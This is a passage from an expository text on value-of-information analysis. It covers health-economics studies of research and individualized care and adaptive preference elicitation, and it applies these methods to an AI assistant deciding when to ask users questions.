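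Analysts can estimate the bias before running a long simulation. Oakley and colleagues draw 21 values of the unknown they care about and run the model 30 times for each, or 630 times in total. They use these runs to estimate how far apart the options are and how noisy the results are. They can then generate thousands of noisy averages for any proposed number of inner runs, without running the model again, and measure how far the highest one overshoots. For a multiple sclerosis model that took seven seconds per run, the estimated bias was still £214 per patient with 1,000 inner runs. An accurate estimate needed about a million runs, which would have taken 81 days, so the analysts replaced the model with a faster statistical approximation.

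An assistant might use a language model to simulate how each booking would turn out for a user, and it might do only ten runs because each takes a lot of compute. Simulating the same users on both flights reduces the bias in the estimate, because much of the error then affects both averages equally. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the bias falls by about two thirds. The assistant can also use half of its runs to choose a flight and the other half to estimate the value of that choice. The estimate is then, if anything, too low on average, and a worthless question gets an average value of zero.

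Choosing among questions adds a further bias. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. In the paper's illustration, reproduced in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest estimate averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction revised some of the simulated figures but confirmed that the shortfall shrinks as the true values become more spread out.

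Their remedy is to adjust each estimate with a prior. Suppose an assistant's questions are worth 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and its estimates have errors with the same standard deviation. It should then move each estimate halfway toward 3. A question estimated at 6 points is worth about 4.5, so it isn't worth asking if asking loses 5 points.

### Confident beliefs that are wrong

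More computation doesn't correct a bad prior. Suppose the assistant's prior puts the share of users who care more about time at 2%, when the true share is 30%. It computes an EVPI of 0.02 × 70 = 1.4 instead of 21. Since a question costs 5, it never asks, and it loses the 6.2 points that asking would have gained on each booking. Ruling out a question because its EVPI is below its cost is normally safe, but here the EVPI comes from the faulty prior.

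Asking one question would be useless to this assistant, even if asking had no downside. If the user replied "time", the assistant would still estimate a 92% chance that the user is price-minded, and it would book flight A. It would book flight B only after three such replies in a row.

The mistake can also last a long time, because an assistant that never asks gets no answers that could correct it. One remedy is to ask some users at random, whatever the calculation recommends. Allowing for wrong replies, this assistant would expect about 21 out of 100 users to answer "time", but about 38 would, a gap too large to be chance. Asking the 100 questions loses 500 points in total, which the corrected prior recovers after 81 bookings.

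The expected value the assistant assigns to such a test depends on how sure it is of its 2% estimate. If it were certain, it would expect to gain nothing from the test. Suppose it allows a 10% chance that the true share is 30%. The EVPI for one booking rises only to 3.4, so asking still isn't worthwhile for a single user. Over the next 1,000 bookings, however, the test has an expected gain of 0.1 × 6.2 × 1,000 = 620 points, which is more than the points lost by running it. A small doubt about the prior is therefore enough to justify checking it if many users will benefit.

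Builders should expect priors to be overconfident. The experts Raiffa described gave ranges that were too narrow, and the probabilities language models state can also be overconfident.

### What the model leaves out

A prior can only cover possibilities that are in the model. Health economists use the term structural uncertainty for doubts about the model itself, such as which treatments it should compare or which events it should include. *Value of Information Choices that Influence Estimates* (Koffijberg, Rothery and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 79 papers and found 16 aspects of an analysis that can change its results, including structural uncertainty. It notes that analysts could include every type of uncertainty, for example by turning each into an uncertain input, but often include only some.

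The flight model leaves out appointments. Suppose one in ten users, among both the price-minded and the time-minded, has an evening appointment that flight A would make them miss, so that flight A is worth nothing to them. The true expected value of A is then 0.9 × 76 = 68.4, slightly below the 69 for B, and the assistant has been booking the wrong flight. Learning whether a user has such an appointment would be worth 6.3. Since people know their own appointments, a question would provide that information, and its value would exceed the 5 subtracted for asking. But the assistant would value the question at zero, however many simulations it ran with the same model.

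Once somebody has thought of appointments, the assistant's builders can add them to the model as another unknown. If two versions of the model are both plausible, the assistant can give each a probability and treat which one is right as another unknown. Possibilities that nobody has thought of are harder to account for. An open question such as "Is there anything else I should know about this trip?" may bring them out, but the assistant can estimate the value of asking it only if the builders have some idea how often the answer reveals something important. Records of cancelled and changed bookings would give them a rough figure.

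### When a free answer does harm

Good's theorem doesn't guarantee that asking is harmless when the assistant's beliefs are wrong. Suppose the prior of 0.7 is correct, but users' replies are right only half the time, not 80% of the time as the assistant assumes. The assistant still books flight B whenever the reply is "time". The earlier formula, 49r − 28, gives the change in utility from following replies that are right with probability r. At r = 0.5 the change is −3.5, so asking makes users worse off on average even if it takes no time or effort.

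A wrong prior can do more damage. Suppose the assistant's prior is that 30% of users are time-minded when only 2% are, the reverse of the earlier mistake. Always booking A would give an average utility of 98.4. If the assistant asks, a fifth of the price-minded users will answer "time" by mistake and get the expensive flight, so the average falls to 91.7, even though the assistant calculates a gain of 11.2 points per question.

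None of this contradicts the theorem, which guarantees an average gain only when that average is calculated with the assistant's own probabilities. If those are wrong, the true average gain can be negative. So a cautious assistant can't just ask more often. It also needs to estimate how reliable the replies are. Its builders can test this by asking some users the same question in two ways or by checking whether users later change the booking. Small errors in the probabilities matter much less, since the flight question is worth asking over a wide range of priors.

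### Facts that matter only together

Even with a correct model, an assistant can go wrong by valuing questions separately. Suppose it has to book dinner for a user and two guests. The usual restaurant is worth 50. A sushi restaurant is worth 100 if both guests eat sushi and nothing otherwise, and each guest independently has a 50% chance of eating it. Without asking anything, the assistant would book the usual restaurant, because the sushi restaurant has an expected value of 25.

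Learning whether one guest eats sushi is worth nothing. If the guest doesn't, the usual restaurant remains the best choice, and if the guest does, the expected value of the sushi restaurant rises to 50, which only equals that of the usual one. Learning about both guests is worth 12.5, because a quarter of the time the assistant can book a restaurant worth 50 more. A myopic assistant, which values each question on its own, would compute a value of zero for both and ask neither, however little effort asking took.

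Asking about the guests one at a time is the best plan, because the assistant needs the second answer only if the first is yes. At 5 points per question, it would lose 7.5 points on average to asking, for a net gain of 5. Asking both questions together would lose it 10 points, for a net gain of 2.5.

The values of individual questions can also add up to more than the value of asking them together, as with the missed connection in the flight example. An assistant that adds them up may therefore ask too many overlapping questions and too few that depend on each other.

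Comparing the EVPI of the whole decision with the value of each question on its own is a check that takes little computation. If the EVPI is 12.5 and two questions are each worth zero, some combination of answers must matter. The assistant can then value questions in pairs, which means 45 pairs for ten possible topics. Pairs are not always enough, though. If sushi is a good choice only when all three guests eat it, any two guests' answers are worth nothing, but all three together are worth 6.25.

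### Curved models

The Gaussian approximation uses the net benefit at the best estimate of an input, which works when net benefit changes linearly with that input. *Estimating the EVSI with Gaussian Approximations and Spline-Based Series Methods* (Li, Jalal and Heath, 2024) shows how inaccurate this can be when the relationship is not linear.

In one of their tests, the net benefit of one treatment minus that of another is −1,000 + 5,000θ², and θ has a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/5. Suppose ten observations leave the best estimate of θ at 0, with a remaining variance of 1/15. Because θ² is positive on either side of 0, this uncertainty raises the true average to −1,000 + 5,000/15 ≈ −667. The Gaussian approximation ignores this uncertainty and gives −1,000.

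Li and colleagues found that the Gaussian approximation greatly overestimated EVSI for nonlinear functions, even though the inputs were exactly normal. They then tested a model of three treatments for a hypothetical genetic disorder. All the methods gave similar estimates for studies of hospital visits, which affect net benefit almost linearly. For studies of the treatments' failure rates, which affect it nonlinearly, the Gaussian approximation was sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

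Their correction adds half the remaining variance multiplied by the second derivative of the net benefit, which measures how sharply the curve bends. In the example this is ½ × 1/15 × 10,000 = 333, giving the correct −667. The corrected method matched the exact EVSI for all four functions tested, including two for which the regression method overestimated it. In the genetic disorder model, it was close to the nested simulation for studies with more than 30 observations but less accurate than regression for smaller studies.

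An assistant will rarely ask anyone 30 questions, so it can't rely on this correction. Yet preferences are often nonlinear. If a user's annoyance equals the square of the waiting time in hours, and a layover is equally likely to last one hour or five, the average annoyance is 13, while the annoyance at the average wait of three hours is 9. For a short batch of questions, an assistant can avoid the approximation by going through every possible set of replies.

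### Multiplying by people and years

The number of people who will benefit from a study, and for how long, can matter more than anything in the simulation. *Home Telemonitoring and a Diagnostic Algorithm in the Management of Heart Failure* counts patients in the Netherlands over five years, rising from 53,140 in 2020 to 61,019 in 2024. Discounting later years at 4% a year gives a total of about 263,000. With a ten-year horizon and no further growth in patient numbers, the total would be about 495,000. A study that cost €4 million and had an EVSI of €10 per patient would be worth less than its cost over five years but more than its cost over ten.

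Koffijberg and colleagues found that analysts commonly choose a time horizon of five or ten years without giving a reason. The right horizon depends on when a better treatment will make the question obsolete, which is hard to predict. Estimates that count only one country's patients can also be too low, since a trial there may help patients in other countries. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) advises analysts to test how much their results depend on the size of the population.

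An assistant has to make the same guess when it saves an answer for later. The flight question is worth 11.2 for one booking and would be worth 112 over ten similar ones. But if, after two bookings, the user takes a job where the employer pays for flights, the answer is worth only 22.4. Asking again from time to time limits the damage from old answers, but it adds more questions.

The estimate also depends on whose gains it counts. Koffijberg and colleagues point out that a study may be worth more or less to the company that pays for it than to society. In the same way, a travel company that earns more from direct flights would value the flight question differently than the user would, and an assistant that used the company's figures would ask at the wrong times.

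### Answers that change too little

Standard calculations assume that everyone acts on a study's result immediately. *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (Heath, 2021) drops this assumption. Its example is a new treatment that reduces the risk of a critical event but can have side effects. The treatment's average net benefit is $5,600 per person higher than that of standard care, but the chance that it is the better choice is only 57%, and no clinician uses it yet. Heath assumes that clinicians start to adopt the treatment once this chance passes 60% and that adoption rises linearly until everyone uses it at 100%, so half the patients would get it at 80%.

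With this pattern of adoption, a study of side effects in 60 patients was worth $6,086 per person, a study of quality of life after the critical event $1,924, and a trial of effectiveness with 200 patients in each arm $1,778. Persuading clinicians to use the treatment based on existing evidence would gain $5,600 per person, more than either of the last two studies.

Slow adoption can make research more valuable. If clinicians are waiting for stronger evidence, a study can change what they do as well as what they know, and Koffijberg and colleagues note that this raises the expected value of sample information (EVSI). Heath points out that ignoring slow adoption can make an estimate too high or too low, depending on the model and on what would happen without the study. Adjusting for it requires a guess about how clinicians respond to evidence, so Heath suggests trying several guesses.

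An assistant has an equivalent problem when it can't fully act on the user's answer. Suppose a direct flight needs a manager's approval, and the manager refuses half the time regardless of the user's reasons. The flight question is then worth 5.6 instead of 11.2, barely more than its cost of 5. If company policy always requires the cheapest fare, the question is worth nothing, and asking it may lead the user to expect a choice they don't have.

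### How often health agencies use these analyses

Few health agencies use these methods routinely. Mohiuddin, Fenwick and Payne (2015), in *Use of Value of Information in UK Health Technology Assessments*, examined publicly funded reports for England and Wales from 2004 to 2013. Of the 203 that combined a systematic review with an economic model, 25 used value of information. Four of those calculated EVSI, and the other 21 calculated only EVPI or EVPPI.

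*A Roadmap to the Use of Value of Information Analysis* (Grimm, Glynn and colleagues, 2024) compared Australia, Canada, England and Wales, the Netherlands and Norway, and found that only the Netherlands required value-of-information analysis in submissions. Dutch guidelines ask for EVPI whenever the probability that a treatment is cost-effective is below 100%, which is true of almost any real decision. Even there, *Implementation Barriers to Value of Information Analysis in Health Technology Decision Making*, which followed a decision about breast cancer screening, calls the method "a long way from being standard use".

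Grimm and colleagues identified obstacles that include people's attitudes and lack of knowledge, difficulties with the analysis, and decision processes that aren't set up to use the results. Faster software helps mainly with the analysis. Smith and Winkler suggest that the optimizer's curse may make decision makers sceptical, because projects chosen for their high estimates keep turning out worse than estimated.

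Some fields also have too few patients for much research to be worth its cost. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* found only three published analyses. One concerned a leukaemia treatment for about six children a year in Ireland. Removing all uncertainty would have been worth €314,455 in total, far less than most trials cost.

Portugal has recently moved closer to this approach. According to *Revised methods guide for economic evaluation studies of health technologies in Portugal*, companies must now use quantitative analysis to identify the main uncertainties about a treatment and list further evidence that could be valuable when the health system reviews its decision.

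## Prostate cancer treatment: the value of knowing one patient's preferences

In most of the earlier medical examples, the unknowns were facts about treatments and diseases, and analysts valued a year of full health the same for everyone. With early prostate cancer, the best treatment also depends on what the patient cares about. Surgery and radiation treat the tumour but can leave a man impotent or incontinent. Observation avoids or delays those side effects, but he lives with an untreated cancer that may grow. Two men with identical tumours can reasonably choose differently because one of them minds impotence more.

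Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, estimated the value of doctors knowing each patient's preferences. According to Espinoza (2012), in *Heterogeneity in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, Basu and Meltzer used preferences collected by time trade-off, in which patients say how much life they would give up to avoid a health problem. If a man is indifferent between ten years with impotence and nine years in full health, a year with impotence counts as 0.9 of a healthy year for him.

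Their measure is the expected value of individualized care, or EVIC. Write i for a patient, a for a treatment, NB for net benefit and E for the average over patients. Then

EVIC = E{ maxₐ NB(a, i) } − maxₐ E{ NB(a, i) }

In the left term, each patient gets the treatment that is best for him, and in the right term, everyone gets the treatment that is best on average. *Prioritizing Research in an Era of Personalized Medicine* (Heath and Pechlivanoglou, 2022) describes the same quantity as an average opportunity loss. Each patient's loss is how much better his own best treatment would be for him than the one chosen for everyone, so it is zero when the two are the same.

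Basu and Meltzer estimate that choosing treatment based on each patient's preferences would be worth about $70 million a year for 65-year-old men with prostate cancer in the United States. They estimate that finding the treatment that is most cost-effective on average would be worth $0.7 million a year.

### An example with two kinds of patient

A small invented example shows how the gap can become so large. Half the men mainly fear the cancer, and half mainly fear the side effects. Surgery costs $20,000 and observation costs nothing. The table gives the value of each man's health in thousands of dollars, with the net benefit after costs in brackets.

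| | Surgery | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Men who mainly fear the cancer | 100 (80) | 60 (60) |
| Men who mainly fear side effects | 82 (62) | 80 (80) |
| Average | 91 (71) | 70 (70) |

Surgery has the higher average net benefit, but only by 1, so a health system that used the averages to pick the right treatment for everyone would gain $1,000 per man over picking the wrong one. The averages are close because the first group's gain of 20 from surgery nearly cancels out the second group's loss of 18. If each man got the treatment that suited him, the average would be 80. The EVIC is therefore 9, or $9,000 per man.

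### Who pays for the choice

This calculation assumes that the men take the price of surgery into account, but a man with full insurance has no reason to. Even if he mainly fears side effects, surgery improves his health by an amount worth $2,000, so he chooses it and the insurer pays $20,000. Everyone then has surgery, and the average net benefit is 71, the same as if nobody had asked about their preferences.

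Similarly, in the prostate cancer model, the annual value of individualized care fell from over $70 million to $0.9 million when Basu and Meltzer left costs out of the choice of treatment but still counted them in the result, according to Espinoza.

In *Economics of Individualization in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, Basu (2011) explains that patients take a treatment if its benefit exceeds the part of the price they pay, so a fully insured patient takes it if there is any benefit at all. In the example, the men who mainly fear side effects would switch to observation if they had to pay a little over 10% of the cost of surgery, and that would recover the whole $9,000. But making patients pay also reduces the financial protection that insurance provides, so an insurer has to weigh that loss against the gain.

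Letting patients choose can even produce a net loss if the default is the cheaper option. *Observation versus initial treatment for men with localized low risk prostate cancer* (Pearson, Barry and colleagues, 2013) modelled men aged 65 and 75 and found that observation was on average more effective and less costly than initial treatment. Some men in that group may still prefer surgery. If one of them would gain $5,000 worth of health from an operation that costs $20,000, asking him and following his preference produces a net loss of $15,000.

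An AI assistant has this problem whenever someone other than the user pays. Suppose it asks users on a flat subscription whether they want a quick answer or a long research run. Nearly all of them may pick the long run, including those who would gain little from it, so their replies would hardly show who needs one. A monthly allowance of long runs would probably make the replies more useful, because each run would leave the user with fewer for later.

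### Differences among people and uncertainty about facts

EVIC has the same form as EVPI, but it averages over people who all exist, rather than over possible states of the world, only one of which is real. The flight-booking table can describe either one user with a 70% chance of being price-minded or 1,000 users of whom 700 are, and the result is 21 points per user in both cases.

A trial's result is useful for every future patient, but somebody has to ask each patient about his own preferences. Learning that one man would rather avoid surgery reveals little about the next man, so the total burden of asking grows with the number of people.

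The two measures also respond differently to more data. Espinoza points out that EVPI depends on the size of the sample behind the average effects, while EVIC depends on how much patients differ. A very large trial could therefore bring EVPI close to zero without changing EVIC. *The Value of Heterogeneity for Cost-Effectiveness Subgroup Analysis* (Espinoza, Manca and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes the two by separating the "static" value of acting on differences shown by existing evidence from the value of collecting more evidence about each subgroup.

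### Glaucoma, and differences nobody can know in time

*The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (Van Gestel, Grutters and colleagues, 2012) applied EVIC to glaucoma, an eye disease that gradually destroys sight, using a model that simulates patients one at a time. The total EVIC was €580 per patient, but the characteristics that doctors know when they choose a treatment accounted for very little of it. Much of the rest could not be obtained. A test that predicted how fast a patient's disease would progress could be worthwhile only if developing and using it cost less than €130 per patient.

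Van Gestel and colleagues found EVIC most informative when it is close to zero. No patient's opportunity loss can be negative, so gains for some people can't cancel out losses for others. If the average is zero, every patient is already getting the best available option, and no test or question about patients' differences can improve on it. An average slightly above zero needs more care, since €1 per patient could mean that one patient in a thousand loses €1,000. A high EVIC is harder to interpret because it may come from differences that nobody can discover before the decision.

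Some of those differences are due to chance. Heath and Pechlivanoglou use a hypothetical treatment that lowers the risk of a critical event from 40% to 20%. With perfect foresight, a doctor would treat only the patients whom the treatment saves. That could be 20% of all patients, if the treatment never causes the event, or as many as 40%, if it prevents every event that would have happened but causes new ones in other patients. A trial can't show which is true because each patient gets only one of the two options, so Heath and Pechlivanoglou recommend calculating the value under a range of assumptions.

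Preferences are easier in this respect, because once a man has said how bad he would find impotence and incontinence, an analyst can value every treatment for him, including those he never receives. This assumes that treatment won't change his view, but it might if people get used to problems they had dreaded.

A few facts about each patient can capture much of the EVIC. Espinoza analysed a British trial of 1,810 heart patients that compared early invasive treatment with a more conservative approach. Across the roughly 557,000 patients expected over ten years, the EVIC was 14,470 years of full health after allowing for costs, or about nine and a half days each. (The thesis prints 14,349, but the two totals it subtracts differ by 14,470.) Treating patients with and without diabetes differently would achieve about 41% of that. Adding five more characteristics, including smoking and earlier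 heart attacks, would raise the share to about 77%, so one well-chosen yes-or-no question can be worth more than the next five together.

### Predicting instead of asking

A doctor or an assistant can also tailor a choice to each person without asking, by predicting what suits them. *Understanding the Value of Individualized Information* (Olchanski, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) tested how good such predictions need to be, using the choice between two clot-dissolving drugs, tPA and streptokinase, for a possible heart attack. In the simulations, patients at higher risk gained more from the better drug, and a model estimated each patient's risk.

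They varied two properties of the model, calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, so about 10% of patients given a 10% risk have the event. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk. It is measured by the c-statistic, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the event than to one who doesn't, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The EVIC ranged from $0 to $700 per person with good calibration, rising with discrimination, and from −$600 to $600 with poor calibration. It can be negative here, unlike the EVIC defined above, because it measures the result of acting on predictions that can be wrong.

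A miscalibrated model could become more harmful as its discrimination improved. The EVIC fell as the c-statistic rose from 0.5 to 0.6, and turned positive only at around 0.8. For example, suppose treating a patient with a drug gains $100 for each percentage point of risk above 5% and loses $100 for each point below it. The average risk is 8%, so the default is to treat everyone. A model predicts only 70% of the true risk.

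- If the model can't tell patients apart, it predicts 5.6% for all of them. Everyone still gets the drug, and nothing changes.
- If it can separate a half with a true risk of 6% from a half with 10%, it predicts 4.2% and 7%. The first half wrongly goes without the drug, and the average loss is $50 per patient.
- If it can separate a half at 1% from a half at 15%, it predicts 0.7% and 10.5%. Both halves now get the right treatment, and the average gain is $200.

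In *Value of Individualized Information in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a conference abstract on the same work, Olchanski, Cohen and colleagues (2015) add that individualizing is most valuable when the average patient is near the threshold for treatment, which is also where bias does the most harm. This is a problem for an assistant that guesses preferences from a user's history, because its guesses may be biased. Its builders should check the guesses against what users say when asked before letting the assistant act on them.

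### A default for many users

Designers of an AI system often look for the behaviour that the average user likes best. The prostate cancer result suggests that this can miss most of the value of knowing users' preferences, and the flight example shows how. Suppose the designers think it equally likely that 60% or 80% of users are price-minded. The average is still 70%, so they make flight A the default. If a survey showed that the true share was 60%, they would switch to flight B, which would then be worth 72 to the average user, compared with 68 for A. If it showed 80%, they would keep A. The survey is therefore worth 2 points per user on average, and also knowing each user's type is worth another 19.

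The survey is still a good place to start, because its cost doesn't grow with the number of users. It would also help the builders decide whether to ask individuals. If answers are right 80% of the time and each question subtracts 5 points, asking each user has a net value of 8.6 points when the share is 60% and -0.2 points when it is 80%.

EVPI is the most that questions to one user can be worth, and EVIC is the same kind of limit for a whole population of users. If the EVIC per user is below the question cost, builders can rule out asking everyone, though it may still be worth asking a smaller group whose members differ more. They could estimate the EVIC by questioning a sample of users thoroughly. Careless replies would inflate the estimate, since random errors look like real differences among people.

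The ceiling also depends on how much doctors already tailor treatment to individual patients, which Basu and Meltzer say future studies should consider. A doctor who talks with patients about side effects has already captured part of the $70 million. Fusiak, Sarpari and colleagues (2025), in *Practical applications of methods to incorporate patient preferences into medical decision models*, found 45 published applications of formal methods, four of them for prostate cancer, and little use of shared frameworks.

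Users of an assistant also volunteer some of their preferences. If half of the time-minded users write "direct if possible" in their request and the assistant books accordingly, the EVIC falls from 21 to 10.5 points per user. Among those who wrote nothing about it, about 82% are price-minded. Asking them the flight question would gain only 3.3 points, less than the 5 points lost by asking, so the assistant should book flight A for them without asking.

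## Prenatal testing: a program that asks until the expected loss is small

Basu and Meltzer estimated what doctors could gain by knowing each patient's preferences, but not how many questions it would take to learn them. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) worked on that problem in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, for pregnant women considering a test for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. Their program chooses each question based on the earlier answers, and stops when it estimates that knowing more would hardly improve its advice.

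In their model, a woman can have chorionic villus sampling (CVS), amniocentesis or no test, and then decides whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests can cause a miscarriage. The risk is higher with CVS, but it is more accurate and doctors can do it earlier. The chance of an abnormality rises with the mother's age, so the recommendation had been that all women over 35 have a test. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice also depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, so a single rule would give some women the wrong advice.

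### The standard gamble

The program measures a person's preferences with the standard gamble, a method based on how much risk she would take to avoid an outcome. The best possible outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The person chooses between a guaranteed outcome in the middle and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If she finds the two equally good at p = 0.8, the middle outcome has a utility of 0.8 for her.

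Interviewers usually look for that point by asking about the same outcome repeatedly with different values of p. This takes a long time, and the result depends partly on the order of the values. People also make the most mistakes near the point where they are indifferent, which is where the usual procedure ends.

The prenatal model has 108 outcomes, because it combines three options for testing, two for the condition of the fetus, three for the loss of the pregnancy, three for what the mother knows and two for whether she can have another child later. Removing the impossible and very rare outcomes leaves more than 70. A full interview, with five gambles for each remaining outcome, would take over 350 questions.

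The program asks about an outcome at a single value of p and then usually moves to another outcome. If the woman prefers the certain outcome at p = 0.6, the program records only that the utility of that outcome is above 0.6.

### How the program works

Before the first question, the program has a prior for the woman's utilities, which it learns from earlier patients. It then repeats four steps.

1. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility, using the average of each uncertain utility. A strategy covers both the choice of test and what to do after each result.
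2. Estimate how much the woman would lose on average if she followed this strategy instead of the one that is truly best for her. If the loss is below a threshold, recommend the strategy and stop.
3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information.
4. Rule out all utilities that contradict the answer, and return to step 1.

Using averages in step 1 gives an exact result, because a strategy's expected utility is a weighted sum of the utilities of its outcomes. Step 2 is a simulation in which the program draws many possible sets of utilities, finds the best strategy for each, and averages the differences.

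In step 3, p can take any value between 0 and 1, but the program only has to check the values at which two strategies tie, because Chajewska and colleagues proved that the best value is always one of these. Suppose the program is unsure only about u, the utility of a miscarriage caused by the test, and considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Having no test is worth 0.70, and having one is worth 0.60 + 0.25u. (The example greatly exaggerates the risk of miscarriage to keep the numbers readable.) The two tie at u = 0.4. With no further information, the program would recommend the test, which is worth 0.725 on average.

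| Question | Value of the answer |
|---|---|
| Is u above 0.2? | 0.015 |
| Is u above 0.4? | 0.020 |
| Is u above 0.6? | 0.015 |
| Is u above 0.8? | 0 |

Only a question at 0.4 exactly separates the women who should have the test from those who shouldn't. A question at 0.6 groups women with utilities between 0.4 and 0.6, who should have the test, with women who shouldn't, and if the answer is no, the program advises all of them against it. A question at 0.2 leads to the opposite mistake.

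The same reasoning works with many strategies. As one utility changes, each strategy's expected utility follows a straight line, and two straight lines cross at most once. If k strategies are each best for some value of that utility, the program has to check at most 2k − 1 values of p. Chajewska and colleagues also showed that k can't exceed the number of nodes in the decision tree, and the program has to go through those nodes anyway to find the best strategy.

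This proof assumes that a woman's utilities for different outcomes are independent, but her feelings about one outcome involving Down's syndrome probably help predict her feelings about another. When utilities are correlated, the program approximates its probability distribution over them with a joint normal distribution to pick a question, but uses the original distribution to decide when to stop asking.

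### Two different measures for asking and stopping

Write u for all the woman's utilities, π for a strategy and EU(π, u) for its expected utility to her. If π̂ is the recommended strategy, the expected loss is

E{ max_π EU(π, u) − EU(π̂, u) } = E{ max_π EU(π, u) } − max_π E{ EU(π, u) }

The two sides are equal because the program recommends the strategy with the highest average. The right side is the formula for EVPI, with the woman's utilities as the unknown. (Strictly, it is an EVPPI, because medical facts such as the condition of the fetus remain uncertain.) So the program stops asking when the EVPI about her utilities is small.

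It chooses questions by a different measure. The value of asking whether one utility is above p is

P(yes) × max_π EU(π | yes) + P(no) × max_π EU(π | no) − max_π EU(π)

where EU(π) is now an average over everything the program still considers possible. This is the myopic EVSI of a single question, on the assumption that the answer is always correct.

As with the flight questions, a low EVPI is a safe reason to stop, as long as the threshold is no higher than the burden of a question, but a high EVPI is not enough reason to ask. The program could keep asking questions that each gain 0.001, however tired the woman was, because the rule doesn't subtract that burden. Chajewska and colleagues say that it would be easy to include and that it varies. For example, a second question about the same outcome is easier to answer right after the first than later.

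### The test on 51 women

Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on utilities collected from 51 pregnant women for an earlier study. They divided the women into five groups and tested the program on each group in turn, using a prior learned from the other four. They ran the tests separately for each possible age of the mother, using all the women's utilities each time. The table shows the results for two thresholds, 0.02 and a looser one below 0.1, with ranges across ages.

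| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average loss of utility | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss of utility | 0.28 | 0.087 |

(The standard deviations printed with these results can't be right, because they are too large for numbers within these ranges.)

The program needed only a few questions on average for a model with 108 outcomes, far fewer than an earlier method. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998) describes that earlier method, which sorted known utility functions into clusters and used a decision tree of questions to find a new patient's cluster. Compared with this method, the newer program had a similar average loss at the looser threshold and a much lower one at the stricter threshold.

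In terms of the standard gamble, a loss of 0.02 is as bad as a two-percentage-point rise in the chance of getting the worst outcome instead of the best. For the woman with the largest loss at the looser threshold, the advice was as bad as a 28-point rise in that chance. The threshold limits the average loss over all the preferences the program includes as possible, so it doesn't protect a woman with unusual preferences.

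The questions were also easier than those in a normal interview. On average, the first was 0.41 away from the woman's indifference point, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13. This makes sense because the program looks for the point where two strategies tie, which need not be near her indifference point.

The evidence is limited. Each prior came from about 41 women, too few to learn how their utilities were correlated, so the reported results treat the utilities as independent. The predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss, which made the program more likely to ask too much than too little, but this might not hold for a different group of patients. The test also assumed that the women's recorded utilities were correct and that answers contained no errors, although Chajewska and colleagues report that many people give inconsistent answers even after training. The program could not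 recover from a wrong answer, because it permanently rules out every utility that contradicts an answer.

### When no single question has any value

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) describes a case in which the program's two measures disagree completely. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, which have an average utility of 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, which average 0.05 each. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the pair the user likes. For each pair, one decision leads to either outcome with equal probability. A seventh decision leads to a safe outcome with an average utility of 0.75.

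Before the system asks any questions, each of the six risky decisions has an expected utility of 0.35, so the safe one is best. If the right pair were known, the system could get 0.95. The expected loss from stopping at this point is therefore 0.20, ten times the stricter threshold in the prenatal test.

Yet each question has a value of zero on its own. If the user says they like an outcome, two pairs remain possible, and the decision for either pair is worth (0.95 + 0.50)/2 = 0.725, slightly less than the safe decision's 0.75. If they say they dislike it, four pairs remain, and the safe decision is further ahead. The example of the two dinner guests had the same problem, because only both answers together could change the booking.

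A myopic system that asks only when a question has a positive value would ask nothing here. The system should keep asking under the prenatal program's stopping rule, but it has no way to tell a useful question from a useless one. Asking about any of the six outcomes would give at least one of the next questions a positive value, while asking about the safe outcome would not help.

A good plan identifies the right pair in two or three questions, 2.67 on average. With Boutilier's deduction of 0.02 per question, the questions subtract about 0.05 and the better decision adds 0.20, for a net gain of about 0.15 if all the answers are correct.

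### Planning the whole series of questions

Boutilier's remedy is to treat the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for planning a series of actions when the state of the world is hidden. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which doesn't change during the interview. The system's possible actions are to ask a question or make a final decision, which ends the process. The user's answers are the observations, and they can be wrong with a known probability.

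If P stands for the system's current beliefs, the value of being in that position is

V(P) = max{ max_d EU(d, P), max_q [ −c(q) + γ Σ_r Pr(r | q, P) V(P_r) ] }

where d is a final decision, q a question with cost c(q), r a possible answer and P_r the beliefs after that answer. The factor γ is at most 1 and can make later results count for less. The important difference from the myopic rule is that V appears on both sides. The value of a question includes the best use of its answer, which may be another question. The system stops when a final decision has the highest value, so it needs no separate threshold.

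The formula is simple but difficult to solve, because there are infinitely many possible beliefs and values of p. Boutilier approximated the solution with a quadratic function, which he trained on randomly chosen beliefs before the system was used. Training took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions. The system could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. Because the system allows for wrong answers, each answer can double the number of pieces needed to describe its beliefs, to as many as 1,024 after ten questions, so it drops the least likely pieces.

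In the ring example, the trained system asked the useful questions. But Boutilier reported that in general it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, because it estimated the value of questions too roughly. It sometimes kept asking about an outcome when it already knew enough to make the best decision. The largest problem in the paper had 20 outcomes, far fewer than the prenatal model. So these experiments show that planning ahead can find questions that a myopic rule misses, but not that it would have given the pregnant women better advice.

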